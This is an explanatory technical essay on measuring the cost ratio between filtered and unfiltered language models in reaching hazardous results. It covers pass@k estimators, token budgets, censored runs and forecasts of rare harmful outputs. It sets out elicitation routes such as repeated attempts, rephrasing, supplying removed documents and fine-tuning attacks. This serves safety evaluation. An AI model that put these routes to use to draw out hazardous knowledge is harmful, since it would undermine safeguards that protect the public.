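# Measuring how much extra inference, time and retries a filtered model needs to reach hazardous results

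## What would it mean for data filtering to raise the cost of a hazardous result?

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Some of that text covers dangerous subjects, such as the biology of pathogens, and a model trained on it may be able to help someone who wants to do harm. One remedy is pretraining data filtering, which means removing the dangerous text before training starts.

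A filtered model can still reach a hazardous result, because it can draw on the rest of science and its users can ask again, let it work for longer, or give it the missing documents. The practical question is how many more attempts, and how much more time and inference, someone needs to get a correct answer from the filtered model than from the same model without the filter.

### How a model learns and what a filter takes out

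Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. If a fact appears often enough, the parameters come to encode it without anyone writing it in, because encoding it helps predict the text. The model may still not be able to recall it readily.

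The software running a language model normally draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the text before drawing the next. One different draw early on can change the whole answer, so the same question may get a wrong answer on one run and a right one on another. An attempt is one independent run that ends in an answer. Many current models write out long intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the user pays for those tokens too.

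Most developers publish little about their filters, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. The researchers used a language model to compile 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazard-related biology, then dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler variant, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text, and one of the same design on the original text. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models repeated a little of their text to reach that total. We call a comparison model of this kind the filtered model's unfiltered twin.

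Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter tokens instead of whole documents, so a news story with one medical sentence loses only that sentence. Hazard-specific filtering is not yet universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a pretraining filter that targets duplicates, personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" content, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

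### Derivation cost and the cost ratio

Derivation cost means the resources a given user must spend with a model to obtain a correct result on a task. It depends on the user because a specialist who spots a wrong answer at a glance needs fewer resources than a novice who has to test it. It also varies by chance, so each figure should be given for a stated success rate, such as 50% or 90%.

The cost ratio compares the two models at the same success rate *s*:

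cost ratio(*s*) = cost with the filtered model to reach *s* ÷ cost with its unfiltered twin to reach *s*

How many more tokens a filtered model needs than its unfiltered twin depends on the success rate required, so the ratio between them should be reported with that rate. Suppose a developer removes all text on tropical medicine, and a user asks how to treat an uncommon fever. The unfiltered twin might reach a 50% success rate after 2,000 tokens and the filtered model after 300,000, a ratio of 150. At a 90% success rate, the twin might need 10,000 tokens and the filtered model 10 million, a ratio of 1,000. If the filtered model never reaches 90%, there is no finite ratio at that success rate.

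Rathi and Radford report a "7000× compute slowdown" on medical text for their largest filtered models, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict that text equally well after about a seven-thousandth of the training computation. This figure compares training computation, so it does not measure the extra inference, time or retries a user would need to get a hazardous result from the finished model.

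Published studies of filtering usually report a single score. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* says the best filters reduced the model to "near-random chance" on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test. That score is informative, but it measures the model at only one, very low level of effort. In the standard procedure from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the evaluator checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its next token. The model writes no working and gets no second attempt.

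Two filtered models could both score 25% on such a test, which is what blind guessing would give, yet differ greatly in how much inference they need to derive the answers. One might stay at 25% however long it works, while the other reaches 80% when it has 50,000 tokens to think with.

A curve of success against effort distinguishes them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting such curves for all evaluations. They put the usual budget at about 16,000 tokens per task on one medical benchmark and 64,000 on a test of expert knowledge; their own runs allowed 10 million and 5 million respectively. If success is still rising where the budget ends, the evaluators have seen only part of what the model can do. The low end of the curve also matters because it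 shows what someone with few resources could get. A flat curve may mean that extra effort doesn't help, or that a time limit or clumsy handling of long texts stopped it from helping. McFadyen and colleagues tested ordinary models, not filtered ones, so only their method carries over to filtering.

### Four routes to a correct answer

The shape of the curve depends on how the filtered model gets to the answer.

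Filters miss some hazardous text. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built caught about 98% of the hazard-related documents in a labelled test set and missed about one in fifty. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents, and they warn that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. A fact learned this way may be hard to elicit, so that the right answer appears in, say, one attempt in 200. A user would then need 200 attempts on average, about 100 times as many as with an otherwise identical unfiltered model that is right half the time.

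Some facts can be worked out from the science that the filter deliberately left in. For example, a strong model may still prove a theorem from the axioms even if every proof of it was deleted from the training text. But no amount of reasoning will recover the street address of a character in a deleted novel. Success on facts that follow from other facts should stay low until the token budget covers the whole chain of reasoning and then climb, while success on arbitrary facts should stay low at any budget. Rathi and Radford see a side benefit in that a model forced to reason at length about a forbidden subject produces a lot of text for a monitoring system to catch. That helps only where the developer runs the model and can monitor it.

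Guessing is the crudest way for a filtered model to reach a hazardous result. On a four-option question, the chance that at least one of several independent blind guesses is right reaches 68% after four guesses and 90% after eight. Guessing is much less likely to work on open-ended tasks. For example, a procedure with six settings and ten plausible values for each has a million combinations. Guessing is also useless without a checker, such as a program, an expert or a laboratory test, to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The unfiltered twin can guess too, so where guessing takes few resources, it lowers the cost ratio towards 1.

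Finally, the user can supply what the filter removed. The simplest way is to paste a document into the prompt or give the model a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in front of their filtered models, the models answered well. The extra effort then lies in finding the document, after which the filtered model takes about as much effort per answer as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues rightly note that if a search tool can find the text, the user could have read it without any model.

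Further training, or fine-tuning, is instead a one-time expense that an attacker can spread over every later question. It requires either a model whose parameters are open to download or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of specialist text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Computation on that scale is cheap, but they expect the text to be the bottleneck, because Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. They suggest that collecting the text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert input.

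Real users would mix these routes. Someone might find part of the answer in a library and have the model work out the rest.

### What the cost is paid in

Filtering can increase the attempts, tokens, elapsed time, money, expert hours or further training needed to reach a hazardous result, but these don't necessarily rise in proportion to one another. A thousand attempts run in parallel use a thousand times the tokens of one attempt but take hardly any longer. A single chain of thought a thousand times as long uses a similar number of tokens, but the user has to wait for all of them to be generated. A filter could therefore make a hazardous result take 1,000 times as many tokens but about the same elapsed time.

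Expert hours are the easiest to overlook, but they can matter far more than the price of the tokens. If each of those 200 attempts at a half-forgotten fact costs one cent, the whole batch costs two dollars. If an expert then needs ten minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 33 hours.

### Proxy tasks and WMDP-Bio

Researchers cannot responsibly publish tests built on real weapons recipes, so they use harmless tasks as proxies for hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their proxy because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while leaving knowledge of biology intact.

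WMDP-Bio is closer to the real concern. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has 3,668 published multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,273 biology questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers aimed to test knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge, or leads up to it, but is not itself dangerous to publish. One question is about which viral vectors, the delivery vehicles of gene therapy, work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. To test the proxy, Li and colleagues compared two models' scores on the public set with their scores on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to release, and found that the models did about as well on both.

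WMDP-Bio measures factual recall, not whether a model can plan a project, interpret an image of a failed experiment or use tools. Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order. They are more confident that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help. That inference is shaky for a filtered model, because a low score shows only that the model could not produce the facts immediately and unaided. It does not show what the model could do with a search tool or an hour of reasoning.

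The test is also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question. They made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of the three models failed to guess. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately. Both block shortcuts, but neither lets the model reason or try again. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* rates a harder virology test, VCT, as substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialisms.

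### Two claims to test

The case for filtering rests on the claim that a filtered model needs much more inference, time or retries to reach hazardous results. For that to hold, the ratio of effort with filtering to effort without it must be large for the users who matter, even when they take the route that is easiest for them. A filter that makes recall take a thousand times more effort achieves little against someone who already has the right document.

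Sceptics argue instead that the protection looks larger than it is because of under-elicitation, which means that evaluators put less effort into bringing out a model's best performance than a determined user would. O'Brien and colleagues concede that attacks like theirs can set only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. Bengio and colleagues, though, describe an "evaluation gap" that is often in the opposite direction, with systems doing better on tests than in practice.

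Weak testing can make a filter look less effective than it is. If evaluators stop so early that the unfiltered twin also fails, the filter appears to do nothing. Weak testing overstates the filter's effect only if extra effort helps the filtered model more than the twin. To find that out, evaluators need to run both models well past the point where most evaluations end.

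## How many attempts does a success take, and how is that estimated?

The simplest way to spend more effort on a filtered model is to ask it the same question again. Much of the mathematics for counting these retries comes from research on code-writing models, which may need many tries to produce one working program.

### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

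pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of tasks, evaluators work out pass@k for each task and take the average.

The difficulty is that nobody knows p. An evaluator can only run the model n times and count the number of correct answers, c. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, dealt with this problem when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with automatic tests that show whether a program works. Running the model exactly k times per problem and counting the solved problems gives a noisy figure. They instead generated 200 programs per problem and used the same 200 to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100:

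estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Any k of the n recorded attempts, picked without looking at the results, all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, just as k new attempts would. Of the C(n, k) possible picks, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share of all-failure picks therefore equals (1 − p)^k on average, which makes the estimator unbiased.

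Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The model gets exactly c successes in n attempts with probability C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). Multiplying that by C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k) gives C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). Taking out a factor of (1 − p)^k leaves the probability of getting c successes in n − k attempts. These probabilities add up to 1 over all values of c, so the total is (1 − p)^k.

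Suppose a filtered model answers a question correctly in 4 of 200 attempts. Ten of those attempts, picked at random, include none of the four successes only if all four are among the other 190. The chance of that is 190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197, or about 0.81, so the estimated pass@10 is about 0.19.

Chen and colleagues found that putting the observed success rate, c ÷ n, into the first formula in place of p consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the shortfall shrinks as n grows. In this example the result is 0.183 instead of 0.187, but the error can be much larger with few attempts. If p is 0.1, the true pass@10 is 0.65, but an evaluator who makes only ten attempts and uses this method will get 0.49 on average. An evaluator who used it and ran the filtered model fewer times than the unfiltered one would exaggerate the filter's effect.

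Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A high temperature makes each answer a little less reliable but the answers more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Evaluators who use one low temperature for every k will therefore understate what many attempts can achieve. They should tune temperature separately for the filtered model and the twin, since the best setting may differ.

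### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts gives a right answer, which assumes that the user can always tell which answer is right. Best-of-n and majority voting each produce a single final answer. In best-of-n, a selector rates all n answers and keeps the highest-rated one. In majority voting, the user keeps the most common answer.

The success rate can be much higher when any attempt counts than when one attempt must be chosen. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a version of Codex that had extra training on correct functions. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one program passed the tests. With best-of-100, which chose the program whose tokens the model was most confident in on average, the success rate was only 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%.

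The gap between pass@k and the accuracy of selected answers widens with more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. Pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with majority voting or a selector model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

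Majority voting is particularly bad at recovering rare knowledge. If the correct answer appears in 0.5% of attempts and a particular wrong answer appears in 10%, the wrong answer will almost always win, and more attempts make that more certain. For a user who can't reliably check answers, pass@k is therefore an upper limit on the success rate.

### From a success rate to a number of attempts

The mean number of attempts up to and including the first success, m, is 1/p. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the user needs m more attempts on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

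The number of attempts needed for a chosen success rate s comes from solving the pass@k formula for k:

k = log(1 − s) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up

Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which their 12-billion-parameter Codex model succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The two formulas give these figures for them:

| Chance of success per attempt | Mean attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
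|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 139 | 460 |

The mean is a poor predictor of how many attempts any one user will need. On the hardest of the three problems, half of users would succeed within 139 attempts, but 37% would still not have succeeded after 200.

### Why averages over tasks mislead

Benchmarks normally report one average success rate over many tasks, and treating that average as the p of a typical task can overstate the chance of success after several attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001. After ten attempts at each, the model has almost certainly solved the easy task and has a 1% chance of having solved the hard one, so pass@10 is about 0.50. A single task with the average p of 0.2505 would have a pass@10 of about 0.94.

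The error is far bigger for the number of attempts a success takes. A task with p = 0.2505 needs about four attempts on average. The two real tasks need 2 and 1,000 attempts, an average of 501.

Filtering may well leave some questions about as easy as before, because the answers appear in ordinary textbooks, and make others nearly impossible. An evaluator who has only the average score cannot tell such a filter from one that makes every question moderately harder. To estimate how many attempts a success takes, evaluators need the number of successes on each question.

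### What zero successes can rule out

A filtered model may fail every attempt at some tasks. If it fails 200 out of 200, its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher.

When 200 attempts all fail, the usual approach is to find the highest success rate per attempt, p, that would still produce 200 straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. At a success rate of 1.5%, a user would need 67 attempts on average to succeed once. So 200 straight failures cannot rule out a model that would give another user a 95% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

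*Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports that rankings by pass@k are often unstable when evaluators make few attempts. It recommends estimating p with a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability given the data and a starting assumption. If the starting assumption is that all values of p are equally likely, 0 successes in 200 attempts gives a mean estimate of about 0.5%. This is more sensible than an estimate of zero, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption, since p could be one in a million if the filter did remove the fact.

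Even with a few successes, the estimated success rate is imprecise. If 4 of 200 attempts succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The mean number of attempts per success could then be anywhere from about 20 to 180.

A test with no successes therefore gives only a lower bound on how many times more attempts the filtered model needs. If the unfiltered twin is right half the time, it needs two attempts on average. A result of 0 out of 200 shows only that the filtered model probably needs at least 67, or about 33 times as many. To support a claim that it needs 1,000 times as many, the evaluator would have to see about 6,000 attempts without a success.

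Pooling the results from many tasks lowers the upper bound on the average p, but not the bound for any single task. If the model fails 200 times on each of 50 tasks, the 10,000 failures put the upper bound on the average p at 0.03%. But the average would also be 0.03% if p were 1.5% on one task and zero on the other 49, and a user who cares about that one task would still have a 1.5% chance of success per attempt.

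Brown and colleagues found that models that rarely succeed on the first attempt can succeed much more often with retries. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though some of that may be lucky guessing. On the programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues speculate that this is because Pythia's training text contained less code. If they are right, a lack of training data, which filtering creates deliberately, can leave a model unable to solve problems in a whole subject even with 10,000 retries. However, these models were small and weak, and programming needs skill as well as facts.

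The same problem affects tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that models which had seemed safe on a single attempt often gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000. They also estimated these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts by using importance sampling, a long-established statistical method. They drew answers from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. In principle, an evaluator could use the unfiltered twin as the altered copy and reweight its correct answers for the filtered model, but the estimate would be very noisy if the two models tended to word their answers differently.

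### Forecasting success at budgets no evaluator can afford

A determined user may make more attempts than an evaluator can run, and a million casual users together certainly will. The evaluator then has to extrapolate the chance of success beyond the number of attempts tested.

Brown and colleagues modeled the logarithm of pass@k as a power law, a × k^b, meaning that it is proportional to a fixed power of the number of attempts, k. When a and b are both negative, pass@k approaches 100% more and more slowly as k increases. The curve fitted most of their models and tasks but fitted some poorly, especially formal mathematical proofs.

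The power-law fit is surprising because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. At p = 0.5, it halves with each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slower curve comes from the spread in difficulty between tasks. The model solves the easy tasks early, and further progress depends on the hard ones. If the tasks' success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is 1 ÷ (k + 1), so 10% of tasks are still unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A single task with p = 0.5 would have a 0.2% chance of being unsolved after 9.

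Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) at large k if the density of tasks with per-attempt success chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. A small b means that many tasks are nearly impossible and that the average success rate rises slowly with more attempts.

The power law therefore breaks down if no task is nearly impossible, because pass@k then rises faster than any power law. That happened with one Llama model in an earlier study of repeated attempts to get past refusals, because every prompt succeeded within the budget. The forecast is also hard to make in practice because it depends on the tasks the evaluator knows least about. If a model's chance of success per attempt is well below one divided by the number of attempts, it will probably score zero, and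 the evaluator cannot tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a distribution of task difficulty that puts the observed share of tasks in the unmeasurable range. On artificial data with a known b, their error in b was about ten times smaller than with ordinary curve fitting.

**The beta-binomial method.** The most common way to extrapolate is to plot success against attempts on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that this misuses linear regression. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not have reached its final slope within the range the evaluator can measure.

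For example, suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, where the first term represents ordinary tasks and the second represents stubborn ones. The rate falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts a failure rate of 0.5% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 5%. The evaluator would underestimate the model's failure rate tenfold and therefore underrate the filter.

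Kazdan and colleagues model how the chance of success, p, varies across tasks instead of modeling the curve directly. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. For a task with a given p, the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts follows the binomial distribution, as for coin flips. Combining the two distributions gives the probability of any set of results, and a computer finds the α and β that make the observed results most probable. The forecast for any k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution.

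If α is 0.2 and β is 1.8, for instance, the average success chance is 10%, and the method forecasts a pass@10 of 34% and a pass@1,000 of 73%. A single task with a 10% chance would reach 65% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 1,000.

They also changed how the evaluator divides the budget among tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. More attempts at an easy task would add little, because the hard tasks determine pass@k at large k.

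Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on earlier studies' records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from mathematics, competitive programming and a set of prompts that models should refuse. From small samples of those attempts, typically between one and 100 per problem, they forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. Their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which Kazdan and colleagues extended to make these forecasts, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, an error that would make a filtered model look better protected than it is.

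The beta-binomial method has weaknesses of its own:

- It assumes that p stays fixed and attempts are independent. It therefore doesn't cover a user who learns from each failure, or a model that sees its earlier mistakes.
- The real spread of difficulty may not resemble a beta distribution, and in that case more data will not bring the forecast to the right value.
- The records behind the tests cannot show success chances below about one in 10,000, so there is no check on the forecasts there.

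The second weakness is serious for filtered models. A beta distribution gives no weight to tasks with p exactly zero, so its forecast always reaches 100% eventually. But a filter may remove arbitrary facts that no amount of retrying will recover. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark where half the tasks had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible. When they divided the attempts equally, their method overestimated pass@1,000 because it could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the hard tasks largely fixed this at k = 1,000, but cannot fix it at every k.

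Users can rephrase a question instead of repeating it word for word, and one phrasing in 10,000 may work far better than the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the target output. They set out to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a very large number of prompts.

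They estimate this probability for each of a few hundred prompts and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores will lie near a straight line, which the evaluator can extend to rarer prompts. On that line, the best prompt's −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a success chance of 0.01% and the best in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives about 0.6% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the best in 100,000.

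Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models from Anthropic, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

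Most of these tests used the probability of one exact wording, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that counted how often real answers contained a key term, the average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues note that a forecast based on ten prompts is sensitive to which prompts are sampled. They also assume that future prompts will resemble those tested, which is doubtful if an attacker adapts.

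Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. According to their analysis, random noise usually pushes the forecast too high, which fits what Jones and colleagues saw. If the scores curve away from a straight line, the error can go either way. If users send a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks, the forecast will be too low, possibly by a lot.

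A filtered model could well have this last problem. Perhaps the filter missed a few documents in an unusual format or language, and only a prompt in the same style elicits their contents. A thousand ordinary prompts would not reveal this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can compensate if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

None of the published tests of these methods used a filtered model. The beta-binomial method is better for repeated attempts at a set of questions, and the method of Jones and colleagues is better for many phrasings of one question. The evidence supports both methods only for extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude.

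### Reading two curves

An evaluator can compare a filtered model with its unfiltered twin by plotting pass@k against k for both on the same tasks. The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in success rate after the same number of attempts, and the horizontal gap is how many more attempts one model needs to reach the same success rate as the other. If k is plotted on a logarithmic scale, equal horizontal gaps represent equal ratios between the numbers of attempts.

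Suppose that on one task the twin succeeds with probability 0.2 per attempt and the filtered model with probability 0.002:

| Attempts | Twin's success | Filtered model's success | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.2% | 19.8 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.0% | 87.3 points |
| 100 | 100.0% | 18.1% | 81.9 points |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 86.5% | 13.5 points |

As the number of attempts k rises, the vertical gap grows from 20 points to 87 and then shrinks to 14, although the two models stay the same. A developer could therefore make the filter look effective by reporting k = 10, and a critic could make it look ineffective by reporting k = 1,000. The horizontal gap is much steadier, because the filtered model needs about 110 times as many attempts as its twin at any success rate, apart from rounding to whole attempts. For a 90% chance of success, the twin needs 11 attempts and the filtered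 model needs 1,151.

Only the horizontal gap gives the ratio of the effort one model needs to the effort the other needs for the same result. The vertical gap is in percentage points of success, which can't be converted into effort without the rest of the curve. The horizontal gap is a ratio of attempts, so it equals the ratio of tokens only if both models use the same number of tokens per attempt.

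With a set of tasks, the horizontal gap usually depends on the success rate at which it is measured. If the twin has p = 0.5 on both tasks in the earlier two-task benchmark, and filtering has cut p to 0.001 on one of them, the twin needs 1 attempt to reach an average success rate of 50% and the filtered model needs 8. To reach 90%, the twin needs 4 and the filtered model needs 1,609, so the ratio rises from 8 to about 400.

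Brown and colleagues found a simpler pattern among models of the same family, whose curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale and differed mainly in horizontal position. If filtering also just shifted the curve, one ratio would describe its effect at every success rate. But those models differed mostly in size, which affects all tasks to some degree, whereas a filter is meant to remove knowledge of some facts and keep the rest.

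Curves can also cross, so that the model that does better with one attempt does worse with a hundred. The best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for right answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that in one case such training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training crossed at k = 64 on a mathematics competition, but those for a 32-billion-parameter model never crossed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a crossing reflects how training redistributes success among prompts, not an absolute ceiling on what the original model can do.

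A filtered model should rarely overtake its unfiltered twin on the subject that the filter removed. A change in ranking as attempts increase is a greater risk when a developer compares two filters, or when one model has had different training afterwards. Angell and colleagues saw two ordinary models swap rank on a safety test after about 1,000 attempts per prompt. A developer who chose between two filters by their single-attempt scores could likewise pick the one that protects less against a user who makes a thousand attempts.

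## What does a verified success cost in tokens, time and money?

Counting attempts works only if they are about the same size. One attempt may be a 1,000-token answer, while another may use 10 million tokens because the model is running as an agent, working through a task with tools over many turns. Suppose a filtered model and its unfiltered twin are both right half the time, but the filtered model reasons for 100,000 tokens per answer and the twin for 1,000. The filtered model then needs the same number of attempts per success on average, but 100 times as many tokens.

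Even repeated attempts at the same question vary a lot in length and outcome. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One run found the answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another got a remainder wrong, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

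### Success as a function of tokens

A cumulative success curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each token count. McFadyen and colleagues build it by recording when each run first submits a correct answer. If three of five runs succeed, after 20,000, 300,000 and 2 million tokens, the curve rises to 20%, 40% and 60% at those points. One batch of long runs therefore also gives the success rate for every smaller budget, as long as the model doesn't behave differently when given a different budget.

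The curve credits a run for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Like pass@k, the curve assumes somebody recognises the right answer when it appears.

Statisticians call a run censored if it hits the token budget. The evaluator knows that the run needed more tokens, but not how many more, or whether its answer would have been right. Jiang and colleagues therefore count right, wrong and unfinished runs separately. Accuracy among finished runs can be misleading. If 18 of 100 runs finish with the right answer, 2 finish with a wrong one and 80 hit the budget, then 90% of the finished answers are right but only 18% of the runs succeeded within the budget. A filtered model that has to reason for longer will probably have more unfinished runs than its twin,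 so dropping them would make it look more capable than it is.

Censored runs still provide information, which matters when an evaluator combines batches with different caps. Suppose that by 1 million tokens, 20 of 100 runs have succeeded, 10 have finished with a wrong answer and 70 are still going. Half of those 70 are censored there because their cap was 1 million. The other 35 continue to 5 million, and 7 of them succeed. Applying that one-in-five rate to all 70 gives an estimated success rate at 5 million tokens of 20% + 70% × 20% = 34%. Counting the censored runs as failures would give 27%. The competing-risks analysis that Jiang and colleagues use applies the same reasoning at every token count. It requires that the caps be unrelated to how well a run is going.

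Evaluators should also report how many failed runs reached the token limit. In one test described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), only 19% of an agent's failed runs on Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A bigger budget could have changed the outcome of the other 81% only if the agent had also kept working.

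### What failed runs add

The average length of successful runs understates the effort needed for a success, because it leaves out the failed runs. The performance assessment guide for *COCO* (2016), a platform for benchmarking optimisation algorithms, treats an algorithm as if it restarted after every failure, and counts the effort in all the failed runs plus the final successful one. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) does the equivalent for coding agents by dividing all the tokens billed by the number of tasks solved.

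Suppose two of ten runs succeed after 1 million tokens each, and the other eight fail at a cap of 5 million. The total is 42 million tokens, or 21 million per success, although each successful run used only 1 million. A user who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would use 10 million, or 5 million per success.

The cap therefore changes the measured cost, and the best cap may differ between the two models. If an evaluator uses one cap for both, a cap that is much too long for the twin overstates the twin's cost and makes the cost ratio too low. A cap that is too short for the filtered model makes the ratio too high. A fair comparison gives each model the cap that minimizes its cost.

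### One long run or many short ones

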